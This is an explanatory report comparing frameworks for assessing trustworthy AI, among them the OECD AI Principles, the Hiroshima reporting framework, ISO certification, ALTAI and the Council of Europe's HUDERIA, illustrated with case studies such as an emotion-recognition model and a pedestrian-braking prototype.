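# Standards and frameworks for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems: a comparison

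## What it means to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy

An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other content. Governments and standards bodies call such a system trustworthy if it has the properties that justify relying on it. Most lists of these properties include reliability, safety, security, fairness and transparency. Many documents now name such properties and set out ways to check for them, including short declarations of values, questionnaires, standards that lead to a certificate, laws, and test programmes for single products. A supplier can truthfully cite one of these documents without answering the buyer's main question of whether the product will work properly where the buyer plans to use it.

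### A bundle of properties

Frameworks differ in the qualities they list as part of trustworthiness, though the lists overlap. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The US framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics, including explainability and accountability.

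Some of these properties can be measured. A tester can count how often a system makes errors, compare error rates between men and women, or attack the system and record how often the attack succeeds. Other properties have to be judged, such as whether a company has made the right person answerable for a system's mistakes, or whether a clerk who approves two hundred automated recommendations a day is really overseeing them.

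Measurement and judgement are hard to separate in an assessment, because someone has to choose the limit that each measurement is compared with. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) applies the Fraunhofer catalogue to a model that sorts facial expressions into anger, fear, calm and surprise for an art installation, where a film changes course with the viewer's expression. The improved version of the model classified 68.19% of test images correctly, against a required minimum of 60%. Accuracy was nearly 70% for Caucasian faces and about 62% for African-American faces, and the paper treats the widest racial gap, 7.85 percentage points, as tolerable. The 60% minimum and the tolerable gap are both decisions, so an assessor who chose stricter limits could fail the same model on the same measurements.

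The choice of what to measure matters as much. An earlier version of the model had a documented accuracy of about 54%. The researchers discovered only through direct testing that it gave its answers with about 27% confidence, when a blind guess among four emotions would give 25%. This means the model was underconfident, which is different from being mostly wrong. But a product that used the confidence score to decide when to hand a case to a person would have had almost no useful information, and the problem was not visible in the accuracy figures.

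### Four objects of assessment

An assessor can examine the organisation behind an AI system, its development process, the model, or the product in use. Assessing the organisation means examining its policies, how it assigns responsibilities and how it handles complaints. Assessing the development process means examining how the team chose the problem, gathered data and tested the system before release. The model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The product in use includes the model, its interface and settings, the people who operate it and the people it affects.

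*Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes governance audits of the company that builds a language model, audits of the model, and audits of the applications that others build on it. Governance audits assess process, while model and application audits assess performance. According to the paper, the three provide effective assurance only when they are coordinated. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) applies the same three types of audit to generative AI more broadly.

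*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a rubric that covers a system from the first decision to build it through to monitoring after release, with separate grades for process and outcome. In the pair of rows on whether the system fits the business, a team can earn a high process grade by studying how staff do the task today and getting agreement to any change, but still receive the lowest outcome grade if the old way of working beats the AI system on every relevant count.

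A model can likewise do well in an assessment while a product that uses it does badly. The emotion model met its minimum accuracy requirement, but it was right only 45.61% of the time for people aged 70 and over. Autischer and colleagues accepted this because they could not find more training data for that group and because elderly people are not the installation's main audience. They added that the problem would have to be fixed before the model could be certified for other uses. If a care home used the same model, its overall score would not change, but the product would work badly for its main users.

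A well-run development process is a reason to expect a decent AI system, but without studies showing that one leads to the other, it cannot replace examining the system itself. Kim and colleagues start from the common premise that design and governance shape how a system later behaves, but they acknowledge that they have not established a causal link, which would take long studies across many fields. Assessors may still be tempted to rely on evidence about process alone, because outsiders can often obtain a procedure more easily than a model.

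### The maker, the buyer and the independent body

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process, system, person or organisation meets stated requirements, which can be detailed or general. Its vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, particularly its *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020).

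In a first-party assessment, the maker or owner does the checking. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first party. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a purchaser, a consumer organisation or a regulator that enforces consumer-protection law. A third party is independent of the maker and owner and has no user's interest in the result. ISO reserves the word "declaration" for the maker's own statement that the requirements are met and "certification" for a third party's, but has no special term for a second party's.

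Writers on AI use these terms more loosely than ISO does. Autischer and colleagues assessed a model they had built themselves, which ISO would call a declaration, although their title suggests otherwise. Kim and colleagues define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this includes a colleague from another department, whom ISO would count as part of the maker. A buyer who sees "independently assessed" in a brochure would therefore do well to ask who employed the assessor.

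The maker of an AI system can see everything about it but has a motive to overlook some of it. An outside assessor does not have that motive but may not have enough data. Kim and colleagues provide four overall grades, the lowest of which is for systems whose assessors did not get adequate access. The buyer knows the setting in which the product must work, which the maker and the outside assessor may not know well, but seldom sees how the supplier trained the model.

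Assessment methods differ in how much they rely on measurement and how much on judgement. A test follows a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the system. An inspection can rely on professional judgement where the requirements are general. An audit gathers information and compares it with requirements set in advance. Many aspects of trustworthiness have no agreed test procedure, so assessing them depends more on the assessor's competence.

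### From standard to certificate

A standards body writes the requirements for a certificate but does not check whether anyone meets them. ISO's *Conformity assessment* tells readers to go to an outside certification body for that. The certification body examines its client and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body, usually a national one, may also examine the certification body and formally recognise its competence and impartiality. Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), has run the worldwide arrangement under which they accept each other's results. It replaced two older associations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) for certification and another for laboratories.

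Accreditation is optional in many settings, so a certificate can come from a certification body that no accreditation body has assessed. Some accreditation bodies keep public registers where customers can look up a certificate. JASANZ's *Exploring Accreditation Standards* describes the register for Australia and New Zealand, which also helps expose fraudulent certificates.

The meaning of a certificate depends mainly on what is being certified. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation runs some part of its work. ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), sets the rules for bodies that certify such systems. A certificate under these rules attests that the management system conforms to a standard, can consistently achieve the organisation's own stated policy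 and objectives, and is operating effectively. Auditors examine samples, so certification does not guarantee complete conformity. ISO also acknowledges that certification bodies get their income from the clients they assess, and treats this as a threat to impartiality that each body must manage.

Bodies that certify products follow a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* (2012). They certify that the product itself meets specified requirements. The amount of testing and assessment depends on the scheme. In the most thorough schemes, the certifier tests the product at the start, assesses the supplier's quality management, and later tests more samples from the production line and the open market. Other schemes require only one initial test of the product type. This difference matters more for AI than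 for household appliances, because a supplier can retrain or replace a model after the test without changing the product's name.

For ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, ISO and the IAF distinguish between certifying an organisation's management system and certifying its products. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* states that customers can expect a certified organisation to supply conforming products consistently, but cannot conclude that any product is superior or has itself been certified. The same distinction applies to AI. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI that controls physical machinery, starts from the premise that a certificate for an AI management system does not certify the safety or security of any system the organisation has deployed.

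Labelling rules for physical goods help to distinguish certification of a product from certification of a management system. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) bars management-system marks from milk bottles and tomato cans, but allows a written statement if it refers to the management system rather than the product. Bureau Veritas, a large certification company, allows product-certification marks on products, but it permits both kinds of mark in brochures and on websites, where software buyers will usually see them.

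### Degrees of binding force

A document's influence also depends on the kind of authority it has. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) distinguishes binding law, voluntary guidance and certifiable standards. A finer scale has six levels.

| Degree | How it binds | What follows from falling short |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | A government or organisation declares its support for stated aims | Criticism |
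| Voluntary adoption | An organisation chooses to follow guidance or a standard | Nothing, or the loss of a certificate |
| Contract or procurement condition | A buyer makes compliance a term of the deal or of the right to bid | A lost bid or a breach of contract |
| Legal defence | A statute lets those who followed a named document rely on that fact if accused | Loss of the defence |
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities presume that whoever follows a cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers | The maker must prove compliance in another way |
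| Legal duty | A law imposes the requirement directly | Fines or other sanctions |

The same document can be more or less binding depending on who uses it. The NIST framework is voluntary, but Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, including in procurement. This makes it effectively mandatory for a company that wants a contract with them. ISO 9001 certification has long worked the same way, as a condition for bidding on contracts.

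The legal position can also change quickly. Colorado's original AI act (SB 24-205) recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes legal duties, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, will apply only from 2 December 2027, because EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them.

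The most common mistake is probably to treat a document as having more legal force than it does. Dhiman calls it "a category error with liability consequences" to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance with a statute. ISO similarly cautions that any statement of conformity, by itself, provides no contractual or legal guarantee. Legal force also does not make a document more informative about a product. A law may require little more than records, while a voluntary test may produce error rates for the product being sold.

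### Five questions for comparing the documents

Documents as unlike as a declaration by governments and a test report become comparable if a reader puts the same questions to each:

1. What does the assessor examine: the organisation, the development process, the model or the product in use?
2. Who does the checking, and who pays for it?
3. What evidence results, and who can see it?
4. What happens to those who fall short?
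5. How far does the result help someone who has to judge a particular product?

In the emotion-recognition case, for example, the assessors examined a model and its training data on two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and they had built the improved model themselves. The evidence consists of a completed questionnaire, accuracy figures by age, sex and race, and publicly downloadable code. Passing the assessment did not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and failing it would have had no legal effect. A gallery that wants to show the film can learn a good deal from the result, and a care home can learn that it should not use this model as it stands, but neither can learn whether the system keeps its visitors' faces private.

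## The OECD AI Principles: a declaration by governments

Endorsement is the weakest degree of binding force, and the leading example in AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 mostly wealthy member countries. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles, grew out of four meetings of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. Forty-two countries approved it in May 2019 (Alexander, 2019, *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*). A month later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

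The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains no requirements that an auditor could check, so it does not lead to a certificate.

### Five principles and five recommendations

The first part of the Recommendation sets out five principles for AI actors, meaning the organisations and individuals that play an active role in building, deploying or operating AI. The OECD Council revised the principles in May 2024, largely in response to generative AI.

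| Principle | Main content | Changes in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality | Explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect rights at every stage, with safeguards such as human oversight | Longer heading (previously "Human-centred values and fairness"); new text on misinformation, misuse and unintended uses |
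| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI and what it can do; give those it harms enough information to challenge the result | Clearer account of what information to provide |
| Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems working properly, without unreasonable risk | Ways for people to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves |
| Accountability | Answer for how systems work, according to one's role | Traceability and risk management moved here from robustness; new text on responsible business conduct |

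Other bodies divide up much the same concerns differently: an EU expert group arrived at seven requirements and NIST at seven characteristics.

The second part recommends that governments invest in AI research, foster an inclusive ecosystem of data and computing, shape a policy environment that supports trustworthy AI, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. The 2024 revision put more emphasis on making national rules compatible, because the number of AI policies had grown so much. All five recommendations concern public policy, so a supplier can neither comply with nor breach them.

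### What a state commits to

An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally binding. The OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry it out, but a state that does little faces criticism at most. Adherence does have one practical use, since it is a condition for joining the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD (OECD, *About our work, partnerships and governance*). The partnership had 46 member countries in February 2026, by the OECD's count.

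The number of adherents is slightly uncertain. The OECD's overview page gives it as 47, the total the OECD (2024) announced in May 2024, which already included the EU. But Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, as reported in Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025), so there must now be at least 48.

The OECD monitors adherents mainly through self-reporting. Twice a year it asks national contact points to report their AI policies in a structured survey, and it publishes the answers in a database. In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions and found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. It concluded that adherents are implementing the Recommendation. The figures are weaker evidence for this than the OECD implies, because they count policies that governments chose to report,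 and many governments would probably have written an AI strategy in those years without the Recommendation.

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) added an index that measures national AI capabilities and progress in implementing the Recommendation. The OECD says the index focuses on the five recommendations to governments, so a country's result does not measure whether its companies follow the five principles. The next formal review is due by May 2029.

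### Why no product can pass or fail

The OECD does not examine products against the principles, and an outside assessor who did so would have to devise most of the test. For example, under the principle of robustness, security and safety, AI systems should "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" throughout their lifecycle, in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions.

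An assessor applying this to a system that transcribes emergency calls for an ambulance service must first choose a metric. The share of words transcribed wrongly is easy to calculate, but it counts a wrong "the" as much as a wrong house number. The share of calls in which the address is transcribed wrongly is more relevant, though it misses errors about symptoms.

The Recommendation does not set a numerical threshold for unreasonable risk, and no single figure could suit both an ambulance service and a website that recommends films. If the system gets the address wrong in 2% of calls, whether that risk is unreasonable may depend on how often human call handlers make the same mistake and whether they check the transcript before sending an ambulance.

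The test conditions can change the result as much as the threshold does. A system that does well on clear recordings may do badly with callers who are whispering, crying or standing beside a motorway. Hoax calls are a foreseeable misuse, but the assessor has to decide how elaborate a hoax to try. Assessing a system over its "lifecycle" is also difficult because the supplier may update the model every few weeks, and someone has to decide which updates call for a new test.

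Two competent assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system and both cite the principle in defence. The assessors of the emotion-recognition model faced the same difficulty when they needed a minimum accuracy. A buyer learns very little from a supplier's statement that its product is "aligned with the OECD AI Principles" unless the supplier also gives the metric, the threshold and the conditions.

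### A definition that became law

The definition of an AI system has been more influential than any of the ethical principles in the Recommendation. It describes a machine-based system that works out its outputs from its inputs. The outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings, and the system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Under the definition, systems also differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

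The OECD Council adopted this wording in November 2023. Adding "content" to the examples of outputs made clear that the definition covers generative AI. The Council also recognised that objectives can be implicit, that input can come from people or machines, and that some systems keep changing once in use.

According to the OECD's review, the EU adopted the updated definition in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, adopted it in its treaty on AI. The OECD adds that the United States and the United Nations use the definition in their frameworks and guidance. The definition began in a text with no legal force, but it now helps determine which products the AI Act covers. A company can argue that its software falls outside the Act because the software is not an AI system under the definition.

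The principles themselves have had a looser influence. The OECD reports that the cross-sector AI principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflect its own, and that Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on them in their national strategies. In September, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a draft resolution inviting states to bring their AI rules into line with both the treaty and the OECD principles (Karamanli, 2026, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*).

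### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also has a non-binding text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's 193 member states, far more than the OECD has, adopted it in November 2021. They included China, which has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation. The United States had approved the OECD principles but was not a UNESCO member at the time.

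The UNESCO text also covers more subjects, with policy chapters on areas such as education, culture, gender and the environment. It is more specific in places, opposing the use of AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour.

For follow-up, UNESCO offers governments a Readiness Assessment Methodology for examining their own laws, institutions and skills. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the methodology to 2023, and CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), a survey by an advocacy group, reports that many countries have used it. UNESCO's separate ethical impact assessment is closer to a product assessment, because a public body can complete it for a single system it plans to build or buy.

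### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The OECD also runs a scheme in which companies describe their own practices. It began with the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 group of large advanced economies launched in May 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who applies the code, and the OECD opened this scheme, a reporting framework, in February 2025.

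The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, as described by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The sections cover:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages risks and secures its information;
- what it publishes about its advanced systems;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
- how it marks AI-generated content;
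- what research on safety it does or funds;
- how it advances wider human interests.

Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which made it easy to answer yes and say little more. The OECD (2026) launched a second version in May 2026, with different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice.

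By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea filed in both years, and the Paris transport operator RATP filed in 2026. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which had none in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new version, but some of them, including the French companies Mistral AI and Capgemini, had no report on the list six months later. Chinese developers cannot take part, because a filer must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the Recommendation.

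Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and only one focused on a model. Organisations often described attacking their own systems to find weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some leading developers relied heavily on links to their own policy documents, so the companies under the most public scrutiny did not always provide the most detail.

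The OECD's 2026 report *Governing agentic AI* looks at AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools with limited supervision. Of 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. This matters because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach. The figures are based on what organisations wrote about themselves, and some may do more or less than they reported.

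According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if its report proves inaccurate or if it acts differently from what it reported. However, someone would first have to discover the discrepancy, and most of the relevant evidence is inside the company. The OECD also warns that listing an organisation does not endorse its practices or AI systems, or certify that it complies with the code.

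Filing a report does not replace compliance with EU law either. A French AI safety organisation compared the new questions with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and OECD's *Bridging frameworks* presents the results as encouraging for companies that want to reuse their paperwork. About 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements, and 58% of those align strongly or partially, so fewer than half of all the questions align even partially.

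Bogen and colleagues recommend that each report show which parts an independent party has audited, who did the audit and what it found. Scoring the reports is more contentious. In the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, researchers describe interviewing 11 of the first 19 filers and presenting a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. Several participants strongly objected, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records the worry that ranking could penalise honesty. The worry is reasonable, because a company that admits a weakness could score below one that writes smoothly about its values. But Bogen and colleagues point out that a careful company gains little from filing if readers cannot tell strong practices from weak ones.

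### The charge of vagueness

Critics say that principles like the OECD's are too vague to guide conduct. Almost nobody favours unsafe or unfair AI, but people disagree about how much error to accept, who should bear it, and which aim should take priority when two conflict. The ambulance service could make its transcripts more accurate for callers with strong accents by keeping more recordings, but this would reduce callers' privacy. The Recommendation describes its principles as complementary and does not rank them, so the service could cite it to support either choice.

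The interviews with Hiroshima filers give the critics some support. The OECD post reports that organisations often use words such as "safety" and "robustness" in different senses, six years after governments agreed on a principle with both words in its title. The post proposes a shared glossary.

Defenders reply that governments had to agree on terms before anyone could write detailed standards. In 2019 they could hardly have settled on error rates for every use of AI. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, describes the principles as a common blueprint that is non-binding so that governments can tailor it to their own rules. The OECD argues that its definitions help adherents use the same language. It notes that NIST uses a simplified version of the OECD's description of the AI lifecycle, the stages from design to retirement.

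The reply works well for the OECD's definition of an AI system, which lawmakers in the EU and the Council of Europe adopted when they needed one. It works less well for the principles. The definition is the most exact part of the Recommendation, so its adoption is not evidence that the vaguer parts guide anyone.

Still, the principles do rule some things out. An employer that secretly used AI to rate its staff, and gave them no information with which to challenge a bad rating, would clearly violate the principle of transparency and explainability. If the employer told its staff about the system and gave them a one-paragraph explanation of each rating, it would be unclear whether that was enough to satisfy the principle.

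## Question lists that apply principles: ALTAI and HUDERIA

The OECD's principle of robustness leaves an assessor to devise the metric, the threshold and the test conditions. A question list gives more guidance by breaking each principle into questions that a project team can answer one at a time. The EU's main list came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, industry and civil society whom the European Commission appointed in June 2018.

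In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), by the same group, turns these requirements into a questionnaire that organisations fill in about their own systems.

| Requirement | What the ALTAI questions cover |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Whether people know they are dealing with AI, rely on it too much, or can step in |
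| Technical robustness and safety | Attacks, faults, accuracy and fallback plans |
| Privacy and data governance | Use of personal data, consent and control of access |
| Transparency | Tracing decisions to data and models, explaining them, and stating the system's limits |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Bias, accessibility for disabled people, and consultation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use, jobs and skills, and democracy |
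| Accountability | Whether outsiders can audit the system, and how the organisation manages risks |

### The questions and the score

Some ALTAI questions concern risks, such as "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" Many others concern steps the team has taken, such as "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" (deliberately attack it to find weaknesses) and "Did you consider other definitions of fairness before choosing this one?" A team could truthfully answer yes to either of the last two after an afternoon's work or after six months'. ALTAI does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups, so the team still makes the decisions that settled the result for the emotion-recognition model.

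The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that people with different skills answer the ALTAI questions together, including developers, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the front-line staff who will use the system. It also recommends assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights first. The group tried out an earlier list in the second half of 2019, partly through fifty in-depth interviews with companies. It then shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations and used fewer adjectives that readers could interpret differently.

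ALTAI also has a web version, in which some questions depend on earlier answers. At the end of each part, the user rates the system from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The software then draws a diagram of the seven scores and lists recommendations.

The organisation receives this result and decides whether to share it. No outside body checks the answers, and a low score has no consequences in itself. The experts explicitly do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

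The guidelines are more influential than this modest status suggests. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes them as the backbone of the EU AI Act's approach to trustworthiness. The Act's preamble also encourages providers of high-risk systems to voluntarily adopt further requirements from the guidelines. Even so, a completed questionnaire does not show that a product complies with the Act.

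### Trials on real systems

*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) applies ALTAI to SMIRK, a prototype that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network uses a camera image to classify the object as a person or not. Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them, focusing on ethics, and four engineers from industry reviewed the result. All eight had taken part in workshops for the SMIRK project.

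Borg and colleagues found most of the questions applicable. Those on emotional attachment made no sense for a brake, and some on user interaction did not fit because drivers interact with the whole car rather than one component. The questions on robustness and safety were all relevant, but so broad that developers would have to make their own case that they had done enough. A supplier could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment on its own. Borg and colleagues proposed less repetitive versions of ALTAI for different industries and stages of development.

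The exercise also revealed specific design problems. After considering a question about over-reliance, the team concluded that drivers must know when the system is operating within its design conditions, perhaps through a dashboard light. A question about detecting harmful behaviour revealed a gap in how later versions would learn from mistakes. Engineers could identify missed pedestrians from when the driver braked, but they would need a feedback button or voice command to learn about needless braking. The team considered needless braking the main hazard because it can cause a rear-end collision.

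Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, used the web version of ALTAI on three pilot projects in health care for older people, covering neurodegenerative disease, physical rehabilitation at home and the exchange of health data across borders. One person answered for each project, and the researchers then held an online workshop with each team.

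Overall, the projects scored best on transparency and worst on technical robustness and safety. Yet the tool advised two of the three to consider telling users of interactive systems that they were dealing with a machine, and two to survey users on whether they understood the system's decisions. These are basic parts of transparency, so the high score may partly reflect the respondents' confidence. Some of the advice was also very general, such as the suggestion to all three projects that they enter contests for AI that reduces environmental impact.

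The project partners called ALTAI reliable and easy to use. They were in a good position to judge its ease of use, but the study could not show that its scores are reliable, because nobody else independently answered for the same project. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical backgrounds got no recommendations from the tool on human oversight or societal well-being, even though the team's system scored lower on these than on the other requirements.

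Answering ALTAI's questions properly takes more expertise than their wording suggests. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which discusses AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions and concludes yes-or-no answers are not enough. Assessors need to understand fundamental rights for one part and cybersecurity and safety standards for another, and a small developer may have nobody who knows either. Rajamäki and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers were unsure whether ALTAI's definitions covered their work.

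### HUDERIA: starting from the people affected

The Council of Europe's method begins with the people whom a system could harm. HUDERIA is a risk and impact assessment "from the point of view of human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and a Council of Europe committee adopted the methodology in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds sets of questions for the first of its four stages:

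1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The team describes the system, looks for risk factors in its application, design and deployment, and maps the people and rights it could affect. It then decides how much further assessment the system needs, or whether to abandon it.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people whom the system may affect, especially those with little influence over its design. It also considers what its members' own backgrounds might lead them to overlook.
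3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team works out how each harm could happen and rates its severity and probability.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The team chooses measures in a set order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, or compensate them.

The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

The first stage includes what the Council calls "zero questions", which help a team decide whether to build or use the system at all. One is whether existing technology would solve the problem better. A housing office planning a chatbot might decide to hire two more people to answer the telephone instead. The team can also end the assessment at this stage if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, so low-risk projects can skip most of the work.

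The COBRA questions come with examples. Those for the number of people affected range from a local charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence to a digital identity system covering more than 50 million people. The chatbot counts as small, but a wrong answer about where to find shelter could be very dangerous, so the number of users alone does not determine the risk.

### How HUDERIA rates severity

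Severity has three components. Scale is the seriousness of the harm, scope covers how many people it affects and for how long, and reversibility is how far those people can return to their earlier position. For each component, the team also considers whether some groups would suffer more than others. It rates probability separately.

Suppose a city uses software to decide who receives housing benefit. Wrong refusals could cause a few families to lose their homes, and paying the money later would not get those homes back. Slow processing could leave thousands of tenants short of money for two months, but most would recover once the payments arrived.

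The Council of Europe does not prescribe a formula for combining the ratings. A team might score each component from 1 to 4, with higher scores for harms that are harder to reverse, and then add or multiply the scores:

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Difficulty of reversal | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few families lose their homes | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Thousands receive late payments | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 18 |

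Adding the ratings ranks the lost homes above the late payments, and multiplying them reverses the order. Two cities could therefore agree on every rating and still set opposite priorities. The Council suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and milder harms to many, but leaves the method to the authorities or the project team.

Users may also change the order of the stages or leave some out, including the consultation. The Council says the COBRA questions are neither minimum standards nor examples of best practice. It had not yet written the detailed materials on consultation and on roles and responsibilities when it published the April 2026 edition. Organisations that want a formal standard can use ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems.

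A finished HUDERIA assessment lists the possible harms, their ratings, the measures the team has chosen and who is responsible for those measures. A buyer can learn more from this than from ALTAI's diagram, because it shows which harms the team considered. The Council of Europe encourages teams to publish their findings where appropriate, but does not require outside review.

### The Framework Convention and its ratification

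The Council of Europe also drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Once the treaty is in force, states that ratify it must meet a baseline for managing the risks and impacts of AI. They may use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. The Council says that HUDERIA has no legal effect and is not a means of implementing the Convention, so a supplier cannot present a completed HUDERIA assessment as proof of compliance with the treaty.

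The Convention is not yet in force. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. According to the Council of Europe, entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by its member states. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories must ratify, at least three of them member states. Until then, the treaty's obligations do not apply even to the EU.

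France, Germany and Italy take part only through the EU's signature, although a Council of Europe leaflet lists all the G7 countries as signatories.

The treaty also lets its parties choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine has opted for other measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, so for companies selling AI there, the treaty's requirements will mostly take the form of EU law.

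### The case for and against self-assessment

The main objection to these questionnaires, as to scoring the Hiroshima reports, is that they can give confident suppliers higher scores than honest ones. Suppose two suppliers sell equally secure products. One has hired people to attack its product, found several weaknesses and fixed most of them. The other has run a quick test and found nothing. Both can answer yes to ALTAI's question about such tests, but the more careful supplier may give itself a lower score because it knows what remains to be fixed. A buyer comparing the two suppliers' diagrams would then choose the less careful one.

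Independent assessors would remove the maker's motive to score generously, but that alone would not make the results comparable. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that even a single field, machine learning in weather and climate science, lacks standard metrics. An outsider scoring a product from 0 to 4 would still have to decide what counts as "adequate". HUDERIA results are also hard to compare because each team can choose how to combine ratings.

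Defenders of self-assessment reply that its purpose is to find problems early, while they are cheap to fix. The High-Level Expert Group presents ALTAI as a way to encourage reflection, and the SMIRK study gives this some support. Planning a dashboard light or a feedback button costs much less than adding one to cars already on the road. A self-assessment also needs no outside assessor, and the team can repeat it whenever the design changes.

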